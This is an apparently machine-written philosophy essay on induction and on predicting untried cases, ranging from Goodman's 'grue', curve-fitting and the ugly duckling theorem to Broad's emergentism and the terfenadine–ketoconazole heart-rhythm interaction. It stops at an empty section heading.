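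When an engineer calls an untouched rod flexible, she extends a description from rods she has seen flex to rods she has not pressed. Goodman thought she could do this without access to hidden powers or possible worlds. She needs a feature, such as being copper, that she can observe in both pressed and unpressed rods and that has accompanied flexing in every rod she has pressed. She can then call the other copper rods flexible.

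But several features may fit. If the rods that flexed were all copper and all lay on the left-hand shelf, she could just as well extend the word to everything on that shelf, including some cast-iron rods that she never pressed. To prefer copper to the shelf, she must already think that flexibility is projectible across things of one metal but not across things on one shelf. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, objects that Goodman's approach also relies too much on strict generalisations. Copper illustrates the difficulty, because hammering makes it harder to bend.

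### Green and grue

With emeralds, the choice between features seems too easy to need explaining. Goodman showed that it is very hard to explain. He picked a time t and defined a new word, "grue":

> A thing examined before time t is grue if and only if it is green. Any other thing is grue if and only if it is blue.

Let t be midnight tonight. Every emerald a jeweller has examined so far is green. Each one is also grue, because she examined it before midnight and it is green. So she has exactly as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green".

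Tomorrow she will open a new parcel of stones from a mine in Colombia. If all emeralds are green, these stones will be green. If all emeralds are grue, they will be blue, because nobody will have examined them before midnight. Both hypotheses fit every stone she has seen so far, but they predict different colours for the stones in the parcel.

On this definition, no stone has to change colour. If all emeralds were grue, the stones in the parcel would have been blue all along. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses a variant on which a thing is grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before 2020, or if it is blue and the time is later. On that version, emeralds would have had to turn blue in 2020 to stay grue. They did not, so we can reject the hypothesis that emeralds are always grue in Dorst's sense. But the same hypothesis with the change set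 in 2040 fits all observations so far.

Goodman could even derive a prediction about roses from the emeralds. He could define an "emerose" as an emerald examined before t or a rose examined later. Every emerose examined so far is grue. If that supports the claim that all emeroses are grue, the jeweller should expect tomorrow's roses to be blue.

Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not enough to make it a trick word. Goodman showed this by defining another word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green" and "blue". For example, he would say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and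 nobody does.

We also cannot require that a law mention no particular time or place. "All grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". If we rejected every hypothesis that has an equivalent mentioning a place, we would have none left.

The example also works without the clock. As Kowalenko points out, Goodman remarked in 1946 that "green, or under the Eiffel Tower and blue" would do as well. The versions without a clock are the worrying ones for someone who has to predict behaviour in a new condition. Suppose a visitor to the Scottish Highlands has seen a thousand mountain hares, all in July and all brown. Each also fitted the description "brown in summer and otherwise white". That description looks as contrived as "grue", but it is the correct one, because mountain hares in the Highlands grow white coats for the winter.

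### The sixth measurement

The same difficulty arises with numbers. Suppose that a student hangs weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilograms from a spring and finds that it stretches by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. If x is the weight and y the stretch, these curves both pass through all five points:

- y = 2x
- y = 2x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

As with the carpenter's two rules for her glue, one of the brackets is zero at each tested value. At 6 kilograms the brackets are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their product is 120. The curves therefore differ there by 120k, where k can be any number.

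| | Stretch at 1 to 5 kg | Stretch at 6 kg |
|---|---|---|
| **k = 0** (the straight line) | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 cm | 12 cm |
| **k = 0.05** | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 cm | 18 cm |
| **k = −0.1** | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 cm | 0 cm |

For any other stretch v at the sixth weight, the student can set k = (v − 12)/120 and produce a curve that fits her five results and predicts v. Computer scientists have since proved related, more general results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Finer tests between her five weights would not help much in practice, because with k = 0.05 the curve stays within two millimetres of the straight line from 1 to 5 kilograms but is six centimetres away from it at 6 kilograms.

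Goodman uses a graph of this sort in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He says that the future will certainly be like the past, but that he has no idea in what way. Wherever the next point falls, it will lie on some curve with the earlier points and so will be like them in that respect. So if the uniformity principle means only that the future will resemble the past in some way, it doesn't rule out any outcome.

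Most people would choose the straight line because it is simpler, but which curve is straight depends on what the student plots. Suppose her classmate records z = y − k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) instead of the stretch y. For the five weights they tested, z equals y, so the two notebooks contain the same numbers. On his graph, the student's complicated curve becomes the straight line z = 2x, and her straight line becomes a complicated one. "Green" and "grue" are related in the same way.

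Rulers measure y, and nobody would make one marked in z, which is a good reason to plot y. But this does not guarantee that the spring will keep stretching in proportion to the load. A steel spring does so only up to a limit, beyond which it stretches more than proportionally and stays stretched. The prediction of 18 centimetres at 6 kilograms would be about right for a spring that passes this limit between the fifth weight and the sixth. A student who expects 12 centimetres needs a reason to think that this spring will still be within its limit at 6 kilograms, and her five points do not provide one.

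### Counting shared properties

The old cases that a new case most resembles are not always a good guide to how it will behave. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman describes three glasses, two filled with colourless liquid and one with bright red liquid. Most people would say the two colourless ones are the most alike. But one of them contains water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red glass contains water with a drop of vegetable dye. For someone who is thirsty, the likeness that matters is between the two glasses that contain water.

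Goodman makes the same point with the example of luggage at an airport. An onlooker compares the bags by size and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination. None of them is mistaken about which bags are most alike, because each is comparing different properties.

Quine (1969) argued in *Natural Kinds* that counting shared properties doesn't give a neutral measure of how alike two things are, because we must first decide what counts as a property. If every possible grouping of things gives a property, then any two things share any number of properties.

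The physicist Satosi Watanabe turned this into a theorem. Philosophers call it the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. To see how it works, take birds that are either white or dark and either long-necked or short-necked. There are four types:

| | Long neck | Short neck |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | P | Q |
| **Dark** | R | S |

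A predicate is anything we can say about these birds that is either true or false of each of the four types. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that is true of every type and one that is true of none. A predicate that is true of two given types can be either true or false of each of the other two, so any two types share exactly 2 × 2 = 4 predicates.

Common sense tells us that P and Q have something in common, since both are white, and that P and S have nothing in common. But the count is the same:

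| Shared by P and Q | Shared by P and S |
|---|---|
| White | White if long-necked, and dark if short-necked |
| White or long-necked | White or short-necked |
| White or short-necked | Dark or long-necked |
| White or dark | White or dark |

Goodman's general formula is that any two things in a universe of n things share exactly 2 to the power n − 2 properties, if we count membership of each possible class as a property. This number grows with n, but it is the same for every pair in a given universe.

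"White if long-necked, and dark if short-necked" does not sound like a real property. Blumson describes a conception of similarity on which we count only the comparatively few "sparse" properties that make things genuinely alike. Peas in a pod are very alike because they share many of these. If colour and neck length are the only sparse properties of our birds, then P and Q share one and P and S share none, as common sense requires.

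But we still have to say which properties are sparse. Suppose a language has a single word, "matched", for birds that are either white and long-necked or dark and short-necked. Its speakers could treat "white" and "matched" as their basic words and define "long-necked" as "matched if white, and unmatched if dark". They would find that P and S have something in common, since both are matched, and that P and R do not. The theorem doesn't determine which list of basic properties is right, so we need some other reason to prefer ours.

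Goodman also considered weighting shared properties by importance, but objected that importance changes with every shift of context and interest. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) argues that his critique contains insights but doesn't justify dismissing similarity. It draws on the psychologist Amos Tversky, who compared things by their sets of features, and on Peter Gärdenfors, who represented likeness as distance in a geometrical space.

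That seems right. Once someone has chosen the features and decided how much each one matters, there is a definite answer about which things are most alike, and psychologists can find out which features people choose. But the carpenter still has to find out how much temperature affects her glue.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer to the riddle, in the last lecture of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, appeals to the history of our predictions. People have used "green" to make predictions many times, and hardly anyone has used "grue". He called a word with a longer record of such use better entrenched. Goodman held that when two hypotheses fit all the evidence but conflict about unexamined cases, we should drop the one whose words are much less well entrenched. The jeweller should therefore expect green stones.

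As it stands, this rule would count against every new scientific term, so Goodman allowed new terms to inherit entrenchment from more general ones. He illustrated this with bags of marbles. Suppose somebody has emptied several bags from a stack and found that the marbles in each bag were all one colour, though the colour differed from bag to bag. If she now draws a blue marble from a new bag, she can predict that the rest are blue, even though nobody has made predictions about that bag before. If every bag had contained a mixture, she could have inferred very little about the other marbles from one blue one.

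This partly answers Mill. The chemist's single sample is like the marble from the new bag, because earlier chemists found that samples of the same substance are alike. Crows are more like marbles from the mixed bags, since birds of one species often differ in colour from place to place.

Many philosophers have nevertheless found entrenchment disappointing. The stones in the jeweller's parcel already have their colour, and it seems odd that English speakers' verbal habits should be a guide to it. Goodman answered that he had never promised a guarantee. He thought that we justify rules of deduction by checking them against the inferences we accept, and justify particular inferences by checking them against the rules, correcting each until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* notes that this procedure was later called "reflective equilibrium". Goodman held that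 induction needs no other justification. On this view, a prediction can be valid even if it turns out false, just as a valid deduction can have a false conclusion.

Dorst points out that people want a solution to the riddle both to sort acceptable inductions from unacceptable ones and to explain why the acceptable ones are acceptable. Goodman thought that an informative way to sort them was all the justification anyone could have. So a critic who complains that entrenchment describes our practice without justifying it also has to show either that we are entitled to ask for more or that entrenchment fails even at sorting.

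Dorst himself argues that it fails on Goodman's own terms, using a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If he is right, she should have answered 5 to be faithful to her past meaning. None of her past sums refutes him, because they all involved numbers below 57.

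Goodman wanted to count how often people have made predictions with "green" and how often with "grue". But all uses of "green" so far were before t, and a sceptic can ask what makes it true that people meant green by it and not grue. Dorst concludes that it is no easier to find out which predicates are entrenched than to find out which groupings matter in nature. To know what people have been predicting, a historian must first extend their use of a word to cases they never met, and entrenchment was supposed to justify that sort of step.

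Most of us will be confident that people meant green. Even so, entrenchment is a poor guide to an untried condition. People have used "brown" in predictions for far longer than "brown in summer and otherwise white", so by this rule the visitor to the Highlands should expect brown hares in January. She could correct that prediction if she knew that stoats and ptarmigan there also turn white, but she would then be relying on her knowledge of animals rather than the history of her words. The rule gives no answer in the carpenter's case, because "holds 20 kilograms" and "holds 20 kilograms above freezing point" both consist of words that people have used in predictions for centuries.

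### Natural kinds

Quine looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in the things themselves. In his view, a projectible predicate is one that is true of all the things of a kind and of nothing else, and a kind is a group of similar things. Two green emeralds are more similar than a green one and a blue one, so green emeralds form a kind and grue emeralds do not. He had already argued that nobody can define similarity by counting properties, so he took similarity as basic and asked how we come to have a sense of it.

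Quine argued that our sense of similarity is partly innate. Without an inborn tendency to find some things more alike than others, a child could never learn a first word from examples. He thought natural selection would explain why this tendency serves us fairly well, because creatures that are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before they reproduce.

Kowalenko gives some evidence that the preference for green over grue does not come from vocabulary. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two colour terms, and found that they most easily remember the same central shades as people who have many. Kowalenko infers that the Dani would find a green emerald tomorrow more like today's green emeralds than a blue one, though they have no word for either colour. If so, people's shared sense of likeness explains their expectations better than their past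 use of words does.

Quine also used kinds to solve Carl Hempel's puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A sheet of white paper is an instance of the second statement, so it seems to confirm the first. Quine answered that non-black things are not a kind. A paper bag, a daffodil and the Atlantic Ocean share nothing that would let us learn about one from another, so "non-black" is not projectible, and we learn nothing about ravens by examining white paper.

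He applied the same idea to dispositions. A lump of sugar that never touches water is still soluble because it is of the same kind as the lumps that have dissolved. Once chemists discovered the molecular structure those lumps share, they no longer needed to rely on anyone's sense of likeness.

Quine needed this last step because innate similarity is often a bad guide. He remarked that colour dominates our sense of likeness but matters little in physics. Carbon monoxide looks and smells like air but is poisonous. If natural selection has given us a useful sense of likeness, it did so in the conditions our ancestors lived in, and we cannot assume that it will serve us as well in others. Quine did not claim to have solved Hume's problem of induction, since the theory of natural selection is itself a product of induction, but he thought philosophers were entitled to use the science they had.

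Scientific kinds are a better guide, but no kind supports predictions about every property. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, and both burn to carbon dioxide, so someone who has burned one can predict what she will get from burning the other. But she would be wrong to predict that graphite cuts glass because diamond does, since graphite only leaves a grey smear. To predict how one sample will behave from another of the same kind, we also have to know which properties go with that kind.

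### Norton's material theory

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher John Norton argued that there is no general rule of induction and that particular facts about the subject matter justify each good inductive inference. In one of his examples, we observe that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees and infer that all samples do. An argument of the same form about wax, with a suitable temperature, would be a bad inference.

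On Norton's account, the melting point of observed bismuth samples supports a prediction about other samples because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally agree in such physical properties. Observed samples of wax don't support a similar prediction, because "wax" is a loose name for many different mixtures. Beeswax melts at a little over 60 degrees and carnauba wax at a little over 80. Some elements are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has crystal forms with different melting points. So even the inference about bismuth carried some risk when chemists first made it, but they could say what the risk was and investigate it.

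Norton's book *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) discusses how Marie Curie described the crystals of radium chloride in general after preparing only a tiny quantity of it. Crystallographers had already established that each substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, though they knew of exceptions such as calcium carbonate, which forms both calcite and aragonite. Curie was therefore justified in generalising from so little. Nobody would be justified in generalising from one crow, or even from thousands of crows in one region, because no comparable fact holds for feathers. Norton can thus answer Mill's question in each case, but he denies that a single answer covers them all.

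He can treat "grue" in the same way. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium absorb some of the light passing through the crystal, whether or not a jeweller has examined it. The jeweller therefore has reason to expect green stones tomorrow, and nothing we know about minerals suggests they will be blue. Mountain hares, by contrast, grow their winter coats in response to shortening days, so a biologist who has seen only brown hares has reason to predict white ones.

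In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman noted that evidence that all iron conducts electricity makes it more reasonable to generalise from one piece of zirconium to all zirconium, but not from one object on a desk to everything on the desk. The evidence about iron fits the hypothesis that things of the same material are always uniform in conductivity, which would explain the difference. But it also fits the contrived hypothesis that things are uniform in conductivity if they are either all of one material or all on one desk. Goodman concluded that we prefer the ordinary hypothesis because it is projectible, which leaves us still needing to explain what makes a hypothesis projectible.

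Norton can reply that this is a problem only for someone who wants one definition of "projectible" for every subject. A physicist can defend the hypothesis about materials by explaining how electrons move through metals, and can refute the one about desks by testing a paper clip and a rubber. But a more careful sceptic would choose a contrived hypothesis that agrees with every test so far, and the physicist would then also have to defend the facts about electrons that she relied on.

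Norton's reply to Hume depends on the same idea. Hume's circularity argument targets a uniformity principle, or at least a general way of reasoning, that could draw support only from itself. If there is no universal rule of induction, no rule has to support itself. The inference about bismuth relies on a fact about elements. Chemists support that fact with measurements of many other elements and with what they know about atoms, which they support with further facts.

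The obvious objection is that each of these facts also goes beyond what anyone has observed. For example, nobody has melted every sample of every element. If we ask what justifies the claim about elements, and then what justifies that, we must go on forever, go in a circle or stop at something unsupported. Also, a person who knew no general facts could not justify a first induction.

Norton accepts that the relations of support include circles. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), he compares the facts of science to the stones of an arch, which hold each other up and would not stay up alone. Just as builders use scaffolding to put up an arch, investigators can adopt a hypothesis provisionally and look for its support later. This is a believable description of how science gets started, and it explains why the physicist can trust her melting points before anyone has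 given a philosophical justification for doing so.

Norton's arch of mutually supporting facts does not answer a sceptic who doubts all the facts at once. The sceptic could replace each fact with a counterpart that agrees with it until midnight and differs afterwards. The new facts would support one another just as the old ones do, and every observation so far would fit both sets. A defender of Norton can reply that nobody has a reason to adopt the replacements, but the sceptic will ask for a reason to keep the originals that does not rely on any of them.

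John Worrall raised a different objection in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2010). He argued that inferences like the one about bismuth are better understood as deductions with an unstated premise. If all samples of an element share a melting point, and one sample of bismuth melts at 271 degrees, then all samples of bismuth do. The deduction fails if, as Norton has it, samples of an element only "generally" agree, because bismuth could be an exception. Worrall and Norton still agree that a prediction's reliability depends on whether the background fact is true and whether it covers the new case.

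Like Ellis's essences, the fact about elements supports predictions about new samples of bismuth but not about new conditions. We cannot infer the temperature at which bismuth melts under ten thousand atmospheres from a thousand samples that melt at 271 degrees under ordinary pressure.

A fact observed elsewhere can sometimes support a prediction about a condition that nobody has tried. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson predicted that pressure would lower the freezing point of water, which nobody had observed. Water expands as it freezes, so water freezing under a loaded piston lifts the load. Thomson saw that if the load did not change the freezing temperature, one could build an engine that did work without any difference in temperature to drive it. Experience with heat engines had convinced him that no such engine was possible. He concluded that water under a load must freeze at a lower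 temperature, and calculated a fall of about 0.0075 degrees for each atmosphere of pressure. The next year his brother William, later Lord Kelvin, put ice and water under pressure and measured very nearly that fall. Bismuth also expands as it freezes, and pressure lowers its melting point too, as Thomson's reasoning implies.

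## Substances and causes in combinations not yet tried

Thomson worked out what ice would do under a loaded piston before anyone had tried it, but people who combine two familiar things often fail to predict the result. Household bleach cleans a toilet safely, and so does an acidic limescale remover, but a cleaner who pours in both at once may fill the bathroom with chlorine gas. She may have used each liquid separately for twenty years, and neither has changed, but that experience did not prepare her for the mixture. In other cases, experience with the separate substances is enough to predict what they will do together.

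### Causes whose effects add up

If one force alone would carry a raft three metres north in a minute, and another alone would carry it four metres east, both together will carry it three metres north and four metres east. In the chapter of his *Logic* called *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill used that name for every case where causes acting together produce exactly the sum of what each produces alone. Anyone who has measured such causes separately can calculate their effects in combinations nobody has tried.

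In Mill's view, causes have their full effect even when they oppose each other. Suppose a stream brings ten litres of water a minute into a tank and a drain takes out the same amount. On this view, the level stays the same because the two effects add up to zero, not because either cause has stopped working.

Mill contrasted this with chemistry. Hydrogen burns and oxygen makes other things burn, yet the water they form puts out fires. Lead acetate is so sweet that people called it sugar of lead, though it contains the acid that makes vinegar sour. He thought we cannot foresee the result of a new chemical combination "until we have tried it by specific experiment".

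The same combination can follow the rule of addition in one respect and break it in another. Two grams of hydrogen and sixteen grams of oxygen make eighteen grams of water, so a chemist can predict the weight of a compound she has never made, even if she doesn't know what colour it will be. Mill thought addition was the general rule in nature, and that every object obeys it in some respects.

Effects can also fail to add up when we increase a single cause, as Hume had noticed about heat and pain. Mill gave the example of a body that expands with a certain quantity of heat, melts with twice as much and decomposes with three times as much.

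Mill thought chemists could predict the results of some combinations without trying them. He cited Berthollet's law that two dissolved salts will exchange partners whenever the exchange can produce a salt that does not dissolve. Silver nitrate and common salt both dissolve in water and silver chloride does not, so a student who knows this law can predict that a white solid will appear when she first mixes the two solutions. Mill hoped that chemists would find more such laws. But the student could not have used Berthollet's law to make this prediction if nobody had encountered silver chloride before.

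### Broad's thesis

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that even when effects add up, we cannot learn this by studying the parts. To predict what a whole will do, we need to know both how each part behaves separately and the law by which these behaviours combine, and neither follows from the other.

He gave the example of two taps, one delivering six litres a minute and the other four. Together they may not deliver ten, even though that seems the obvious total. If they draw on the same pipe, each will probably run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the volume will change slightly when the water mixes, even if each tap delivers as much as it did alone.

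The same is true of forces. A velocity of three miles an hour in one direction and one of four miles an hour at right angles to it combine to give five miles an hour, and physicists had to discover this rule by experiment. Broad argued that when we think we are predicting a whole from its parts alone, we are relying on a "suppressed premise". We have examined other wholes, found a law connecting their behaviour with that of their parts, and assumed that it also holds for this one.

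For moving bodies that assumption is a good one, because physicists have checked the law in wholes of very different kinds. That is why someone can predict the behaviour of an unfamiliar watch or clock from its parts. Broad doubted whether chemists had anything similar, and he stated the doubtful possibility in general terms. It comes to this:

Some wholes consist of parts A, B and C in a relation R, and every whole of that form has a certain property. The parts also occur in wholes of other forms. Even complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in those other wholes would not be enough to deduce that a whole of the form R(A, B, C) has the property.

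Broad called such properties emergent. He called a theory mechanistic if it holds that someone who knew enough about the parts, in isolation and in simpler wholes, could always deduce the properties of the whole.

Silver chloride was one of Broad's main examples. A chemist who studied only pure silver and pure chlorine would learn nothing about what they do together. Broad added that, as far as anyone then knew, studying all the other compounds of silver and of chlorine would not help her either. Similarly, nobody could deduce the behaviour of common salt from that of sodium, chlorine, sodium sulphate and silver chloride. He also thought that what we know about oxygen and hydrogen separately gives us no reason to expect them to combine at all.

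The thesis is about deduction. Broad agreed that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, in that combining them in the right proportions and arrangement always gives the same result. So once a chemist has examined one sample, she can predict the next. The thesis concerns the first sample ever made. It also doesn't depend on the limits of human ability. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms and do any calculation. If the properties of silver chloride are emergent, even the archangel cannot predict them until it has come across a sample.

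Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim objected in 1948 that this definition makes even weight emergent. To deduce the weight of a whole, we need the weights of its parts and also a law that weights add, which does not follow from the parts' weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad* replies on Broad's behalf that we can learn this law from other wholes. Having weighed many compounds, we can apply the law to one that nobody has weighed, so its weight is deducible in Broad's sense. A property of a whole is emergent only if we would have to learn its law from wholes of the same kind.

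### Quantum mechanics and the chemical bond

Within two years of Broad's book, physicists began to do what he had said nobody could yet do. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to two hydrogen atoms and showed why they bind. Their method gave about two thirds of the measured strength of the bond, and later calculations came much closer. In the 1960s, Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated it precisely enough to reveal a slight disagreement with the best measurement. The spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg then measured it again and confirmed their calculation.

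In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), Brian McLaughlin argued that successes of this kind, more than any philosophical objection, put an end to the view Broad had described. They do refute the suggestion that each compound has its own ultimate law, because the same equation covers hydrogen, common salt and silver chloride. An archangel who knew that equation could calculate the properties of a compound nobody had made. This would not have troubled Broad much, since he had said only that chemistry seemed emergent as far as anyone knew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was open to chemistry being reduced to physics.

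His point about the suppressed premise still holds. To calculate how two hydrogen atoms bind, Heitler and London needed a rule for how two electrons behave together, and no study of a lone electron could have supplied it. Wolfgang Pauli had arrived at the rule in 1925 from the light given off by atoms with several electrons. So physicists, too, learned their law of composition from combinations they had observed, and they assume that it also applies to new molecules when they use it to study them.

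They have good reason to assume this, since the law has succeeded for a vast range of atoms and molecules. But it is still an inference from observed combinations to an unobserved one, as their use of the classical laws inside the atom had been. Before 1925, a chemist had to examine silver chloride to learn about it, but quantum mechanics made other observations relevant, so the spectrum of helium is now part of the evidence about silver chloride.

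Broad thought that the archangel could not predict one kind of property even if all of chemistry were mechanistic. It could deduce that ammonia dissolves readily in water and work out how the gas would affect the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But it could not know what ammonia smells like unless it had smelled some or someone had told it. The explanation of chemical bonds does not answer this argument, which concerns conscious experience. Someone who only wants to predict whether people will move away from ammonia does not need an answer.

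The calculations are also far too hard for most of the combinations people care about. Nobody works out what two medicines will do in a patient by solving the equations for the electrons. Broad remarked that chemists and physiologists are forced to behave as if the things they study had emergent properties, whether or not they really do, and this is still largely true for physiologists.

### Masks, finks and capacities

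Two things can also be combined so that one stops the other from acting. A large dose of heroin can stop a person's breathing. If a paramedic injects naloxone, the patient starts to breathe again, because the naloxone occupies the receptors in the brain on which heroin acts. The heroin is still in the blood and has lost none of its power. Philosophers use the word "mask" for a condition that, like naloxone here, stops a disposition from showing itself without removing it.

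Whether a disposition has been masked or removed matters for prediction. Naloxone masks an opioid's power to stop a patient's breathing, but it often wears off in an hour or so, and some opioids last much longer. A friend who sees the patient walking about and concludes that the danger is over has mistaken a masked disposition for one that is gone. The patient may stop breathing again without taking any more of the opioid.

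A fink works differently, as in the reverse of Martin's dead-wire example, where a device makes a live wire dead as soon as something touches it. Many houses contain something close to this, a safety switch that cuts off the current within a fraction of a second when it starts to leak through a person's body. A meter will show that the wire is live until somebody touches it. An electrician who relied on the meter alone would predict a lasting and possibly fatal shock, and would be wrong, because touching the wire also cuts off the current.

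With a mask, someone who examines the thing carefully can find the power at any time, and should expect it to act if the mask goes. With a fink, the power she finds beforehand will be gone when it is needed, so she also has to ask whether the event she is predicting will itself change the thing. In both cases, a long record of harmless contacts doesn't assure her that contact will be harmless when the naloxone has run out or the safety switch has jammed.

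The philosopher Nancy Cartwright bases her general account of causes on cases in which one cause obstructs another. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), she argued that when we say aspirin relieves headaches, we mean that it has a capacity to relieve them, which it carries from one situation to another and which other causes can help or obstruct. We do not mean that a headache always, or even usually, goes away after someone takes an aspirin. Gravity pulls on a pin that a magnet has lifted off the table just as it pulls on a pin lying there.

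Mill had already made a similar point. *A System of Logic* at first simplifies by treating each effect as if it came from a single cause and never mixed with the effects of other causes. Mill then drops this simplification and recommends stating causal laws as tendencies, since other causes may always counteract them.

If capacities are stable, they explain why the single careful experiment that Hume allowed can be so useful. An investigator measures what one cause contributes and uses the result where many causes are at work. She still needs to know which other causes are present and how their contributions combine, neither of which she can learn from the capacity.

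A critic may object that claims about capacities can never be wrong, because whenever aspirin fails to relieve a headache, we can say that something obstructed its capacity to do so. This objection is fair when nobody can say what the obstacle was, but it is much weaker when we can find the obstacle independently, as a doctor can find naloxone in a blood sample.

A more serious difficulty is that some things lose their capacities when combined with others. Sodium reacts violently with water, but the sodium in common salt does not, and nothing else in the salt is counteracting a capacity to do so. We could say that sodium has a further, latent capacity to become harmless when it meets chlorine. Broad thought it made little difference whether we credit each element with countless latent properties of this kind or admit that we have no law for predicting its compounds. We learn of such a property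 only after someone has tried the combination. Cartwright allows that causes can interact in this way, so her account supports a prediction only if we have reason to think that the capacity survives in the new mixture.

### Terfenadine and ketoconazole

Terfenadine went on sale in the 1980s as a non-drowsy hay-fever drug. In autumn 1989, doctors at the National Naval Medical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, described the first recognised case of the drug disturbing a patient's heartbeat, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*. *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use*, a teaching page from the US Food and Drug Administration, outlines a case published in 1990. A 39-year-old woman was taking terfenadine and an antibiotic on prescription, and had treated herself for thrush with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug.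 She had palpitations and kept fainting.

Her electrocardiogram showed torsades de pointes, a fast, irregular heart rhythm that can kill. It also showed a very long QT interval, roughly the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recharge for the next beat. Corrected for heart rate, her interval was 655 milliseconds, when about 400 is normal.

One case could not show which drug was to blame, or whether either was. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that the manufacturer told doctors there was no conclusive evidence that terfenadine had caused such events. Peter Honig and colleagues then tested the combination and published their results in 1993. According to NEJM Clinician (1993), six healthy volunteers took 60 milligrams of terfenadine twice a day for a week and then added 200 milligrams of ketoconazole twice a day, the same doses the woman had taken. The QT interval lengthened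 in all six, and the investigators stopped the ketoconazole within a week in four of them because of changes in the electrocardiogram.

*The Role of Interaction Model in Simulation of Drug Interactions* (Wiśniowska and Polak, 2016) reports an average corrected QT interval of 408 milliseconds before any drug, 416 on terfenadine and 490 on both drugs. The paper also collects results from several similar trials, from which one can calculate the changes below.

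| Drug taken with terfenadine | Terfenadine alone | Other drug alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ketoconazole** | +8 ms | Not reported | +82 ms |
| **Clarithromycin** | +1 ms | −2 ms | +21 ms |
| **Erythromycin** | +14 ms | +15 ms | +34 ms |
| **Paroxetine** | +6 ms | Not reported | +5 ms |

Clarithromycin and erythromycin are closely related antibiotics. Someone who added the separate effects would have predicted a lengthening of 29 milliseconds with erythromycin, which was nearly right, but none with clarithromycin. The groups were small, so differences of a few milliseconds may be due to chance, but the 82 milliseconds with ketoconazole is very unlikely to be.

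The explanation lies in an enzyme called CYP3A4. When someone swallows terfenadine, the enzyme converts nearly all of it into another substance, fexofenadine, before it reaches the general circulation. Fexofenadine relieves hay fever and leaves the heart alone. Unconverted terfenadine blocks the channels through which potassium leaves heart cells as they recharge, and so delays the next beat. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting doses, describes this effect as "normally clinically silent" because the enzyme removes the drug so thoroughly. Ketoconazole inhibits the enzyme. In Honig's trial only one volunteer had a measurable level of terfenadine in the blood before taking ketoconazole, at 7 nanograms per millilitre. Afterwards, on Wiśniowska and Polak's reading of the published graph, five of the six averaged about 49. (NEJM Clinician reports a detectable level in all six.)

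Mill's tank is a good model of this, with terfenadine as the stream and the enzyme as the drain. If the drain can carry off all the water the stream delivers, opening the stream does not raise the level. Plugging the drain when no stream is running does not raise it either. Doing both makes the tank overflow. The stream and the drain obey Mill's rule of addition throughout, yet the effects of opening one and plugging the other do not add up. Whether effects add therefore depends on which causes we count, and a doctor who counts each tablet as a cause has picked causes whose effects do not add.

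This also means that the danger was not emergent in Broad's sense. Investigators could have learned how the body disposes of terfenadine by studying people who took nothing else. They could have found that ketoconazole inhibits the enzyme by giving it with some other drug, and that terfenadine blocks potassium channels by testing it on isolated heart cells. Someone who knew all three facts could have predicted, before anyone took the two drugs together, that the combination would lengthen the QT interval. Terfenadine could also cause harm without a second drug. Wiśniowska, Tylutki and colleagues (2016), in *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*, report that the arrhythmias also followed overdoses and occurred in people with damaged livers.

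Predicting how large the effect would be is harder, because it takes a law of composition. Suppose two drugs would each block 40 per cent of the potassium channels if taken alone. Wiśniowska and Polak compare three rules for what they do together, none of which assumes that either drug strengthens or weakens the other:

- The simple sum, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, gives 80 per cent.
- The Bliss rule treats the drugs as acting independently, so the second blocks 40 per cent of the channels that the first left open. This gives 64 per cent.
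- The Loewe rule treats the second drug as a further dose of the first, acting at the same place. This gives about 57 per cent.

Studying each drug more closely on its own would not show which of these rules to use, unless we also knew where each drug acts. When Wiśniowska and Polak used the rules in computer simulations of Honig's trial, they predicted increases of 29 to 45 milliseconds, whereas the observed increase was 82. They already knew the mechanism and had included ketoconazole's effect on the enzyme. But their model predicted a peak terfenadine level of about 20 nanograms per millilitre, when the volunteers' was nearer 49, which probably accounts for much of the error. For most of the other trials, their average predictions did not differ significantly from the results.

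### The number of combinations

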